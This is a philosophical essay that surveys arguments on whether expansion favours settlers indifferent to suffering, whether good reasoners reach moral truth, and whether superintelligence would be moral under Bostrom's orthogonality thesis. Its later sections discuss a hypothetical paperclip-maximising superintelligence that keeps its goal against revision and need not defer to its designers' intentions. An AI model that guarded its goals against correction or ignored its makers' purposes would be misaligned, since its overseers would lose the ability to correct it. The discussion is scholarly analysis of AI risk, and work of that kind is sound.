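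Buhler thinks concern about suffering is especially likely to lose. In his example, one group has humane values, meaning its members want happiness and want to avoid suffering. Another group, the "positive utilitarians", also wants happiness but doesn't mind suffering at all. Both groups might cause suffering as they expand, but only the humane group will slow down to prevent it. Buhler's "disvalue penalty" is the amount of bad, by an agent's own standards, that it would cause by producing as much good as it can. If unrestrained expansion brings 4 units of suffering with every 10 units of happiness, the humane group's penalty is 4/10. The positive utilitarians' penalty is always zero, because they don't count suffering as bad.

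Suppose the two groups start with equal resources and compete for 100 galaxies, and each group's share is proportional to the effort it puts into expansion. A settled galaxy contains 10 units of happiness and, without precautions, 4 units of suffering. The humane group weighs a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering equally. Moderate precautions take 10 per cent of its effort and halve the suffering, while full precautions take 40 per cent and prevent all of it.

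| Humane group's precautions | Galaxies it wins | Suffering per galaxy | Happiness minus suffering in its galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 4 | 300 |
| Moderate | 47.4 | 2 | 379 |
| Full | 37.5 | 0 | 375 |

If the group cares only about what happens in its own galaxies, it will choose moderate precautions and lose a little territory. If the penalty were 8/10, moderate precautions would leave it with 284 units and full precautions with 375, so it would choose full precautions and let its rival have 62.5 galaxies. A humane group gives up more territory as the penalty increases.

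Taking precautions is not disastrous in a single round, but the disadvantage compounds if each group's resources in a new round are proportional to the territory it won in the last. After ten such rounds, a group that always takes moderate precautions ends up with about 26 per cent of the territory, and one that always takes full precautions ends up with 0.6 per cent.

A victory for the positive utilitarians would be much better than a victory for Locusts, at least if the penalty is small. By humane standards, 100 galaxies run without precautions are worth 600 units when the penalty is 4/10, compared with 1,000 if the humane group ran them all with full precautions. Without precautions, they are worth only 200 when the penalty is 8/10, and they are worse than empty space when it is above 10/10. So it is worst for humane settlers to lose in the same cases where they have to slow down most.

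### Harm that can't wait

Like the Eudaimonians, the humane group could expand at full speed now and prevent suffering later. Buhler thinks this fails for several reasons, any one of which would be enough to cause some selection against concern about suffering.

Expansion itself might involve minds that suffer. Programs that steer probes or run factories may work better if they feel something like pain when they are failing. A critic of Shulman's post asked what would follow if every probe that ran out of energy felt as if it were starving. Shulman replied that probes consist mainly of fuel, engines and shielding, and factories of machinery, so there is little room in either for computation. He added that even if the control programs had terrible lives, the happiness that settlers later created with whole star systems would far outweigh their suffering. That is a good answer for someone who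 adds up happiness and suffering, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks it wrong to cause severe suffering for the sake of other people's happiness.

Settlers also have to prepare for conflict before they meet anyone. Once a rival threatens to torture prisoners unless the settlers surrender a galaxy, it is too late to start working out how to discourage such threats. This preparation takes effort that a group indifferent to suffering could put into expansion.

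Values can also go slightly wrong. An agent that wants to create happy minds has to know how minds work, and a small error in its instructions, or a malicious change to them, might make it create miserable ones. Buhler compares this with an agent that likes buildings and dislikes trees. A faulty design for a building is very unlikely to produce a forest, but happiness and suffering are much closer. Shulman's error-correcting copies protect against damage in transit but don't help if the designers misunderstood happiness, so a humane group has good reason to test its designs for longer before it launches anything.

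Finally, many people think causing suffering is worse than failing to prevent it, and people who worry about suffering also tend to doubt that settling space is a good idea. People with these views might travel slowly or stay at home. They could join the enthusiasts and try to make the project more careful, but Buhler expects the enthusiasts to push out anyone who slows them down much, leaving only critics who don't press very hard.

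One of Buhler's readers counters by citing the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a society can keep making discoveries only if it tolerates criticism and corrects its errors. Such a society should correct its moral errors too, and would either come to care about suffering or have a good reason not to. Another, much darker possibility is that agents who hate suffering would be formidable because they are willing to destroy space instead of settling it. Physicists don't know whether empty space is completely stable. If it isn't, someone might be able to set off "vacuum decay", a change that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Buhler knows little about the physics but thinks selection for such destructive values would be more complicated and fragile than selection for ordinary expansion.

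If Buhler is right, later generations will probably create happiness without much encouragement but can't be relied on to prevent suffering. He therefore suggests that longtermists give more priority to lasting safeguards against suffering. He also suggests that preventing human extinction may matter somewhat less than they think, because aliens who settled our region instead would have gone through similar selection. This second inference is weaker because, as one reader objected, it requires selection to give very different civilisations almost the same values, and Buhler doesn't know whether selection is that strong.

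### Does it cost too much to stop and think?

Moral reflection could be a handicap of the same kind. In *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference*, Buhler imagines that Denmark wants to follow the moral truth, which requires producing as much as possible of one thing and as little as possible of another. France just wants to occupy as much territory as it can. The Danes have to divide their effort between expanding and making sure their expansion is moral. They might even discover that they shouldn't expand at all. The French can put everything into expansion, so they win even though the Danes were right.

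Carlsmith includes a similar case in his list of ways good values could lose. If a strategy would cause a lot of suffering, an agent that would reject it after a moment's thought could gain an advantage by never thinking about it. A commenter on his talk ranks a rushed launch of probes, which would favour unreflective agents, alongside Locusts as a threat to the value of the future.

Neither Buhler nor Carlsmith estimates how much settlers would lose by taking time to reflect. A pause before launch delays a probe by the same amount however far it travels, whereas a lower speed puts it further behind with every light year. If there are no rivals, a 10,000-year pause would lose about two millionths of the reachable universe, by Ord's estimate.

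When a civilisation has rivals, how much it loses by pausing to think depends on how far away they start. Suppose again that all probes fly at nearly the speed of light. If the rivals live in galaxies 2.5 million light years apart, a 10,000-year pause reduces the more thoughtful side's share from 50 to 49.8 per cent. If they live 10 light years apart, a five-year pause reduces it to 25 per cent, and a ten-year pause leaves that side with nothing beyond its home. If they live around the same star, any pause could be fatal. So a civilisation with no close competitors can think for a very long time without losing much, while factions that share a solar system can hardly pause unless they agree to wait for each other.

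However, they may not have to finish thinking before they launch. Shulman points out that probes could carry an instruction to obey later orders from home. A probe that flies at 99 per cent of light speed takes about 10.1 million years to cross 10 million light years, while a radio message takes 10 million. The people at home could therefore reflect for about 100,000 years after the launch and still get their conclusions to the probe by the time it arrives. At 99.99 per cent they would have only 1,000 years, but the probe could claim its galaxy and then wait for instructions.

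This lets settlers reflect on how to use the galaxies without losing much speed, as long as the probes can recognise genuine orders and rivals can't forge them. It doesn't help with decisions settlers must make earlier, such as whether to launch, what risks to take with the probes' minds, and how to treat anyone they meet.

In a reply to Buhler's essay, Dai questions whether reflection is a handicap. He suggests that a civilisation may need to be able to do philosophy, and be moved by the results, to become truly powerful. He notes that philosophy helped the West become dominant by giving it logic and science. If the same ability also leads to moral truth, the Danes might have better ships as well as better values. Buhler said that he hadn't seriously considered this and that it changed his mind somewhat. But he thinks the argument works only if the orthogonality thesis is almost completely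 false, because otherwise some powerful agents will reason just as well and want something else.

Another reader thinks Buhler concludes too much from what happens at the frontier, since most people in Hanson's model eventually live far behind it. A civilisation also can't put all its spare resources into both expansion and competition among its own members, so the two kinds of selection can't both be as strong as possible. People who fall well short of the moral truth may still be influenced by it, as humans sometimes are, which could affect what they do with the space they have already won.

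History supports only part of Dai's suggestion. As a third reader observed, European powers used science and better ships to colonise other continents and commit genocide there. The reasoning that brought them power did not reliably make them act better, at least not soon enough to spare the people they conquered.

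## The coherent Caligula: would a better reasoner find moral truth?

Buhler stipulates that his Danes know the moral truth. The optimist's third link, that good reasoners reach moral truth, implies that they could have found it by thinking. The philosopher Allan Gibbard's "ideally coherent Caligula", named after the cruel Roman emperor, is a hard case for this view. This imagined Caligula's aim in life is to make other people suffer. He knows all the ordinary facts, including exactly what his victims feel. He makes no errors of logic, his aims don't conflict, and he would keep them however long he thought about them.

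Caligula understands people and makes no mistakes in reasoning. A moral realist can say he still misses a moral fact, namely that other people's agony is a reason not to cause it. Other philosophers say he misses nothing. They may find him just as repulsive and be just as keen to lock him up, but they don't think a better argument would change him.

Caligula is an excellent reasoner if that only means being well informed and consistent, but he may be a terrible one if a good reasoner must also recognise what is worth wanting. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at pursuing goals, which does not require recognising which goals are worth having.

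### Pain on a Tuesday

Derek Parfit, who spent much of his career defending objective reasons, gave an example that doesn't involve cruelty. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those on future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He has no strange theory about Tuesdays and knows the pain will be just as bad, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference was irrational in itself, because the day of the week makes no difference to how much something hurts. If he was right, an aim can be mistaken even when it rests on no false belief, so Caligula's aim might be mistaken too.

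The philosopher Sharon Street defended the man in her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports her point that if his preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are in conflict. On Monday he might pay £10 to swap Wednesday's headache for an agonising operation on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would pay everything he has to undo the swap. He may look irrational only because his Monday and Tuesday preferences conflict. If so, the example wouldn't show that a preference can be irrational because of its content.

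We could remove the conflict by supposing that he doesn't mind the operation on Tuesday either, but then it's doubtful that he is in agony at all. A better test is a man who is in agony on Tuesday and wants it to stop, but who still judges, whenever he considers his life as a whole, that Tuesdays don't count. Many people will still feel that he is making a mistake, and because his considered view never changes, it can only be a mistake about what matters. A defender of Street could reply that we feel this because we can't help imagining Tuesday with our own preferences in place of his.

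Parfit held more broadly that facts give us reasons directly. What agony is like gives everyone a reason to avoid it, whatever they want. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* applies this to AI, arguing that a machine vastly cleverer than any human would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. It gives moral realism about an 85 per cent chance of being true and, after considering objections, gives Bostrom's orthogonality thesis about 50 per cent. The argument requires both that such reasons exist and that minds can detect them.

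### Where our starting points come from

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that realists can't explain how we would detect moral truths that don't depend on our attitudes. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and hardly anyone thinks that a favour is a reason to harm the person who did it. Creatures with the opposite attitudes would have left few descendants. Street suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and our considered moral views would have been different too.

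A realist has to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to moral truth. If there is no relation, relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. A realist may reply that people can reflect and correct their course. Street answers that we can only assess a value judgement using other value judgements, which evolution also influenced. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. If she is right, greater intelligence wouldn't help much, because a cleverer person would reason faster but still rely on value judgements that evolution influenced.

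Alternatively, the realist can say that evolution favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Parfit suggested that nature might have selected us for our ability to respond to reasons, as it selected giraffes for their long necks. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. The feeling that you ought to return favours gets you to return them, much as a reflex pulls your hand away from a hot surface. That feeling would have helped our ancestors just as much if it matched no moral truth. Artiga (2015) replies in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the main objections to a link between evolution and moral truth all fail.

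Street finds it far-fetched that most of our values are wrong, so she rejects realism and concludes that what is valuable depends on the valuer's attitudes. On this view, Caligula has reason to pursue what he wants, though the rest of us have excellent reason to stop him.

A common worry is that the argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, considers whether it would also undermine realism about reasons for belief. Evolution influenced our sense of evidence too, yet few people think that what counts as evidence depends on our attitudes. Realists can fairly raise this objection, but it is easy to explain why accurate everyday beliefs helped our ancestors survive, since one who misjudged where a cliff ended would fall off it. It is much harder to explain why true moral beliefs would have helped, because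 moral behaviour seems to help whether or not the belief behind it is true.

### Is impartial benevolence the exception?

Street's argument would be less damaging if at least one moral belief didn't come from natural selection. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) argue in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle of universal benevolence is such a belief. Under this principle, each of us is morally bound to regard anyone else's good as much as our own, unless it is smaller or we are less able to know or achieve it.

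Evolution is unlikely to have produced this belief directly, because someone who acted on it would spend time and food on strangers' children. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that it is a by-product of reason. Our ancestors evolved the ability to reason because it solved practical problems, but once they had it, they could hardly avoid discovering some truths that didn't help them survive. If this is right, intelligent beings from another planet should also discover the principle, and Caligula would be failing to see it.

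De Lazari-Radek and Singer also try to solve a problem that made Sidgwick despair. He found it just as reasonable to pursue only one's own good as to pursue everyone's, and he couldn't show which should take priority. They argue that evolutionary explanations undermine the case for self-interest but not the case for benevolence.

The philosopher Roger Crisp argued in *Rossian pluralism egoism and pleasure* (2016) that egoism is no more vulnerable to the evolutionary argument than benevolence is. Evolution favours creatures that look after themselves and their relatives, so it shouldn't produce a belief in pure egoism any more than a belief in pure impartiality. Crisp repeats this point in a 2025 paper, also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, but is now more inclined to favour benevolence on other grounds. He imagines visiting two planets. The inhabitants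 of one sacrifice value for no reason, while those of the other give up their own good to help others and put no weight on who benefits. The first group now seems to him more open to a charge of irrationality than the second.

Crisp doubts that the principle is as widely accepted as de Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest. They cite thinkers from traditions including Judaism, Confucianism and Buddhism, but he replies that the benevolence those traditions teach mostly depends on roles and reciprocity, and is far from complete impartiality. He also suspects that the vast majority of rational people would say it is self-evident that we owe more to our own children, which Sidgwick denies.

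A deeper problem is that universal benevolence doesn't say what anyone's good consists of. Someone who thought suffering was good for people could accept the principle and torture everyone impartially. To rule this out, de Lazari-Radek and Singer need the belief that suffering is bad. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that this belief is among the easiest to explain by evolution, because a creature that enjoyed being injured wouldn't have survived long.

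Kahane argues that if an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit our preference for our own children, it also discredits our belief that pain is bad. The surviving beliefs about well-being would be those with no evolutionary use, such as the view that a good life consists of ascetic contemplation. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that reason independently confirms that pain is bad, a parent can say that reason independently confirms a special duty to her children. Kahane thinks many people would sooner give up realism and strict impartiality than the belief that pain is bad.

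Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, tries to defend that conviction by reversing the usual explanation that evolution made us hate pain. Perhaps all creatures hated pain from the beginning because it really is bad for them, and evolution then favoured those that happened to feel it when they were injured. Bramble also notes that an animal that already hates pain gains little from also believing that pain is bad.

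This is ingenious, but it needs an explanation of how the badness of pain could affect the behaviour of a very simple animal. Bramble considers the rival hypothesis that the hatred and the link with injury evolved together, and rejects it mainly because pain seems to deserve our hatred, but it would probably seem that way on either hypothesis. He also mentions young children who don't hate pain, which is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that no creature can fail to notice how bad it is.

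Because of Kahane's dilemma, de Lazari-Radek and Singer need some other ground for trusting their intuition about pain. Once they have one, the appeal to evolution adds little to their case. The dilemma still leaves open whether reason can discover moral truths.

### Does history show people learning morality?

Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues from history that minds have been detecting moral truths. In 1800 no country was a genuine democracy by modern standards, and now about half are. Slavery, which Aristotle defended, is illegal everywhere. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Attitudes to torture, conquest, race and the position of women have moved in the same direction. Huemer calls this direction liberal, meaning respect for the equality and dignity of persons and opposition to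 needless violence.

He argues that natural selection can't explain the change. If liberal values always helped people reproduce, they should have appeared long ago. If they never did, evolution explains only the older, harsher values, which helps the liberal realist's case. And if they began to help only recently, the change was still far too fast for natural selection, since racism didn't decline in America in the 1960s because a gene for it disappeared from the population.

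Huemer's own explanation is that people have a limited ability to see moral truths, and that those who are slightly less biased than others become reformers. They rarely get far ahead of their time, because it is hard to break completely with one's culture, but the next generation can start from where they stopped. John Locke argued for religious toleration but refused to extend it to atheists, because he thought promises and oaths could not bind them. Later reformers extended it to atheists. If Locke was ahead of his neighbours because he reasoned better, a much better reasoner might be centuries ahead of us.

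The trend has other possible explanations. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster 2019) argues that the historical evidence fits anti-realism better. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on Hanson's blog, attributes most of the change to rising wealth. Huemer rejects a version of this idea because rich aristocrats in the past weren't liberal. But the post points out that wealth can affect a society differently from the individuals in it. For instance, rich people save more than poor people, but rich societies don't save more than poor ones. A country could therefore become more liberal as it grew richer even if its richest members were never especially liberal.

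Huemer argues that if each change in moral opinion had a separate explanation, it would be a strange coincidence for so many to go in the same direction. But a common cause, such as wealth, would remove the coincidence. The post adds that history shows moral opinions changing, not necessarily converging, and that they may be as varied now as they were thousands of years ago. The changes in different countries also aren't independent evidence, because the countries have traded with, copied and conquered one another throughout the period.

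It is also unclear whether the reformers won because they reasoned better. Huemer assumes that they saw through errors and infers from this that they were more rational, so this part of his account can persuade only people who already think the reformers were right. Caligula could see the same history as a long decline, even though most of us think the reformers were right and have good reason to by our own standards.

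### Four predictions about a much more intelligent being

Philosophers with different views of morality should expect different things from a being far more intelligent than we are. Realists who think we can discover moral truth through reason expect it to know more of that truth. Other realists think moral truth exists but that we have no reliable way to find it. Constructivists such as Street hold that moral truths exist but depend on what an agent would value after full reflection. Street counts this as a form of anti-realism because, on this view, no value is independent of everyone's attitudes. In the table, "anti-realism" means the stronger view that there are no moral truths, even ones that depend on attitudes.

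| View | What the being would come to believe | What "better moral understanding" means | What would count as evidence of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism with rational access | More of the moral truth, whatever values it started with | Knowing more moral truths, for better reasons | Beings with very different origins reach the same conclusions independently |
| Realism without access | Whatever its origins lead it to believe, however clever it is | Having truer moral beliefs | Nothing we could recognise |
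| Constructivism | What follows from its own values | Knowing better what one's values imply | Its judgements survive new facts and the removal of contradictions |
| Anti-realism | Truer things about the world, but no moral truths | Nothing, literally, though people may use the words to praise attitudes they share | We could show that it is informed and consistent, but not that it is right |

Only a realist who thinks we can reach moral truth through reason expects Caligula to reform if he becomes more intelligent. A constructivist like Street thinks that, by his own standards, Caligula already reasons about value as well as he could. Kantian constructivists disagree, because they think being an agent commits one to respecting other agents. They have to show that Caligula contradicts himself somewhere, but Gibbard describes him as consistent.

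We can't tell which view is correct from agreement among humans. We share an evolutionary history, so constructivists also expect us to agree about a good deal, as do realists who think our beliefs merely reflect that history. Agreement between species that evolved separately would be much better evidence for rational access, though they might adopt similar rules for cooperating simply because the rules work. The evidence would be stronger if they also agreed about things that brought them no advantage, such as how to treat animals too weak to retaliate or bargain.

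Moral realism may not be comforting, even if we can discover moral truth by reasoning. A commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* points out that if our present moral beliefs are mistaken, the correct ones could look almost arbitrary to us. A being that discovered them might do things we find monstrous and be right. An optimist who welcomes the moral truth, whatever it is, can accept this, but most people who hope that intelligence will bring goodness want something they would recognise as good.

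### From mathematics to ethics

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that because intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, they tend to have true moral beliefs. One might similarly expect a being much better than us at mathematics and science to be better at ethics too. But intelligence leads to truth only when there is evidence or something else to reason from. If no trace survives of what Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, no historian can find out, however intelligent.

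Huemer replies that numbers don't cause anything, yet we know a lot about them. So even if moral facts don't cause anything, that alone can't show that we can't know them. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* similarly argues that a mind able to grasp facts about mathematics and possibility should be able to grasp moral facts as well. This is a good reply to the claim that knowledge always requires causal contact, but it leaves open whether our moral intuitions are reliable in the way our mathematical ones seem to be.

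Other fields have ways to detect mistakes, but ethics has very few. Astronomers can test a theory of planetary motion by checking whether Mars is where the theory predicts. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line even if they could not have discovered it, and some mathematical mistakes are exposed when a bridge collapses. When Caligula plans a massacre, he soon learns whether the plan worked, but nothing that happens afterwards shows him that he was wrong to want it. Most people would count his victims' screams against the plan, but only because they already care about suffering.

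Mathematics is less secure than this comparison suggests, because every proof starts from axioms. In the discussion of *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a commenter recalls Euclid's parallel postulate, which seemed so obvious that people assumed it without noticing. Mathematicians later found equally consistent geometries in which it is false. The commenter suggests that morality may have axioms too, and that an intelligent being could start from different ones. Mathematicians can accept several geometries because they can work out what follows in each, but someone deciding whether to stop Caligula needs to know which moral system to act on.

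We can get some feedback on our moral beliefs by checking whether they are coherent. If I think that pain matters equally whoever feels it, and that I may ignore the pain of foreigners, I have to give up one of these beliefs. But coherence doesn't determine which one, and Caligula's beliefs are as coherent as anybody's.

Whether coherence is also evidence of truth depends on where the beliefs came from. Suppose ten witnesses answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If they all agree, they are about 98 per cent likely to be right, provided both answers were equally likely beforehand. If nine of them copied the tenth, the chance that they are right is still 60 per cent. And if each has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, ten independent witnesses who agree are almost certainly wrong. When our moral intuitions fit together, a realist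 like Parfit can treat them as moderately reliable witnesses who agree. Street would say that many of these intuitions came from the same source, and that if realism is true we have no reason to think the source was reliable. Greater intelligence makes a being better at checking whether its intuitions agree but doesn't by itself make them more reliable.

Some of what makes a good scientist should still carry over to ethics. A more intelligent being would know more about which animals feel pain and what a policy will lead to. It would notice when a moral argument contradicts itself and when an apparent principle is really a prejudice. Many moral mistakes depend on such errors. Locke's case against atheists depended partly on a claim about whether they keep their promises, which anyone could have checked by dealing with a few atheists. Better reasoning could greatly improve the ethics of agents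 who already care about others, whichever metaethical view is right. It is doubtful whether it would do the same for agents who start from something quite different.

Experts in ethics haven't converged as experts in mathematics often do. Crisp writes that agreement among moral philosophers looks as distant now as it did a century ago. He thinks a philosopher who disagrees with people as able as herself should suspend judgement, even though her own view will still seem true to her. A far more intelligent being would not be our equal, so perhaps we should defer to it, as most of us defer to astronomers about the age of the Earth. But we trust astronomers partly because their predictions come true. If the more intelligent being told us that pain on Tuesdays doesn't matter, very few of us would believe it, and we would probably conclude that its intelligence didn't extend to ethics.

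## A superintelligence with a trivial goal: does moral knowledge motivate?

Bostrom imagines a superintelligence, a mind far better than any human at nearly every mental task, that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It is uncertain whether even a flawless reasoner would discover the moral truth, but suppose this machine knows all of it, including that it ought not to turn people into paperclips. If the optimist's fourth link holds, meaning that agents who reach moral truth act on it, the machine will stop.

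Bostrom would not object to the supposition. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where the paperclip example first appeared, he accepts that a superintelligence could easily think better than we do about morality, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but he doubts that this would determine its goals.

### Possible, easy to build, or likely?

In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Just as a point on a graph can be far along one axis and anywhere on the other, an agent of any intelligence could have "more or less any final goal". The words "more or less" allow for exceptions, such as a very simple mind that lacks the memory to hold a complicated goal, or an intelligent mind that urgently wants to become stupid and so might not stay intelligent for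 long.

Because of such cases, Armstrong (2013) says in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that the agent can't function, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

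People who argue about the thesis often have different claims in mind.

| Claim about the paperclip machine | What it means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible | A superintelligence that wants only paperclips could exist | A reason why no mind could plan that well and want only that |
| It is as easy to build as any other | Whoever can build a superintelligence can give it this goal with no extra trouble | Goals that designers can't instil, or that change as the machine improves |
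| It is likely | The superintelligences that somebody actually builds will often want things like this | Evidence that the usual ways of creating intelligence also create decent goals |

Bostrom's thesis is only about possibility, and he adds in a note that it might not be easy to give a superintelligence a goal of our choice. He does think it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes the claim that such minds can exist from a stronger one, that pursuing a goal intelligently involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. For example, if aliens paid us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make many.

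Few critics deny that a paperclip machine is possible. A commenter on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* calls the thesis obviously true in principle but obviously false in practice, because people would find some combinations of intelligence and goals much easier to build than others. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers defend a claim about possibility but then rely on one about likelihood, and so exaggerate the danger from AI. Likelihood matters most for the future of the cosmos, because a mind has to be built before it can take any galaxies. But even if paperclip machines were rare, one could be enough if it had a head start.

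### The argument from Hume

The simplest argument for the thesis comes from Hume's view of motivation.

1. Beliefs alone don't move anyone to act. An agent also needs a desire that the action would serve.
2. Greater intelligence gives an agent truer beliefs and better plans.
3. Neither of these is a desire for something for its own sake.
4. So greater intelligence doesn't by itself give an agent a new final goal.

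Someone who learns that a café serves excellent coffee will go there only if she wants coffee or something else the visit would bring. Likewise, the machine could learn that sparing people is right and still not spare them, because it has no desire to do what is right.

Many philosophers reject the first step, so Bostrom explains how the thesis could survive without it. A mind might have an overriding desire or lack a moral faculty. He also suggests that a mind might be so alien that it has nothing like our beliefs and desires, yet still steers the world towards a goal. A theory of how human beliefs lead to action wouldn't apply to such a mind.

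Armstrong avoids the dispute about motivation. Suppose engineers can build an oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the results of possible actions. They connect it to an ordinary machine, no smarter than a person, whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The ordinary machine uses the oracle to find how many paperclips each possible action would produce, then takes the action that produces the most. Together, the two machines are a superintelligence with a trivial goal. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to explain why nobody could build the oracle, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

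This is a strong argument that such a mind is possible, but not that anyone would build one. Armstrong also considers the idea that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a few goals. He replies that designers who foresaw this would try hard to prevent it, since they want the machine to serve their own goals, so the idea holds only if they all fail.

### Why the machine would keep its goal

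Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why the machine would rarely give up its goal of making paperclips. Suppose it considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for what is better is the number of paperclips, so it compares how many it would make under each goal. It would nearly always make more by keeping its current goal.

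There are exceptions. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures the machine and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine agrees, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The machine rewrites its goal at once because doing so will lead to more paperclips. Bostrom mentions another case, in which an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal and lets others verify this, so that they will trust it enough to make deals.

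Häggström admits his reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal like making paperclips. Anyone who thinks moral knowledge motivates by itself will reject that assumption.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to how people use the thesis. The usual argument that superintelligent AI is dangerous has two premises: such AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond our control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think each is true only on a different meaning of "intelligence". The first requires general intelligence like ours, only more of it. The second is about purely instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at reaching a goal that someone else has set. Because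 the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon's example is a machine that plays chess or Go. Today's best programs play far better than any human and threaten nobody, because they process nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to take a wider view and notice that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing or killing its opponent. But Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine with this wider view would stop there. A human player can also see that it might be kinder to let a child win, or that something else matters more than the game. They think it is arbitrary to assume that a machine could have the ruthless thoughts without the moral ones.

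Häggström replies that the machine could have these thoughts, since it can think anything that we can, but it might not accept them all. A more intelligent mind also rejects more falsehoods. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. If "better" means something else, such as "causes less suffering", the machine can see that keeping the promise is better without caring.

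Häggström's first point won't persuade a moral realist, who thinks "better" has a meaning that doesn't depend on the machine's goals. The second is more important, and the philosopher Leonard Dung builds his main reply on it in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). Dung points out that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do, and might write the best ethics papers. But if it wants only paperclips, it has no motive to act on its conclusions or to change what it wants. Müller and Cannon show that it would be able to reconsider its goal, but it would also need a reason to do so that matters to it.

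An obvious objection is that people sometimes revise their deepest goals on moral grounds. Dung first replies that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. I don't find this convincing, because a hunger striker still wants food but lets a moral conviction outweigh that want, so the conviction itself seems to be a motive. I find his second reply better, which is that humans and machines are very different, and a machine's goals may come from a process that has little to do with its reasoning. A moral argument can appeal to most people because being decent is already one of the things they care about, whereas the paperclip machine's only goal is to make paperclips.

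Dung's reply repairs the argument for danger. We can use "intelligence" in the general sense throughout and say that a machine with excellent moral understanding might still not care. Müller and Cannon anticipate this repair and ask whether moral insight without moral motivation is really possible. They also ask whether a superintelligence without any motivation would be dangerous, but Dung's machine is motivated to make paperclips. Müller and Cannon are right that the danger doesn't follow from a definition of intelligence, and that someone has to defend the claim that a machine can understand morality without being motivated by it, but they haven't shown that this claim is false.

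### A goal the machine has to work out

Dung's reply assumes that the machine already has a definite goal to protect. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks it might not have one, because even "make as many paperclips as possible" is vague. A machine that takes it literally has to know whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a computer simulation. It also has to know whether something is still a paperclip when there is no paper left to clip and nobody left to clip it. Programmers couldn't answer all these questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is. Bostrom agrees that a machine would have to learn any goal as complicated as human values.

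But it is hard to see how anyone can learn a final goal. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, that reason seems to reflect a deeper goal it had all along. If it changes its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen replies that a machine could work out its goal by making its beliefs and aims cohere, without treating any of them as fixed. People seem to do something similar. Someone who wants a good life but isn't sure what that involves gradually fills in the details by seeing which of her aims fit together.

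Petersen then tries to get from coherence to ethics.

1. A coherent planner has to cooperate with its future selves, because it relies on them to carry out its plans.
2. Software can copy, split and rewrite itself, so for a machine there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. What connects them is a shared purpose.
3. The same connection runs backwards to the people who designed the machine, so their purposes help to determine its own. It can guess why they wanted paperclips, and will therefore make useful ones.
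4. The designers' purposes shade into those of other people. A machine that tries to make everyone's goals cohere is more or less reasoning ethically.

The third and fourth steps are the weak ones. We know that natural selection shaped our desires because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, but people who use contraceptives aren't confused about what they want. A machine could likewise know what its makers intended and treat that as merely a fact about its history. It would defer to them only if it already wanted to do what they meant. Even a machine that took other people's goals into account could work against those goals. Gibbard's Caligula, whom Petersen himself mentions, knows what his victims want and aims to frustrate it.

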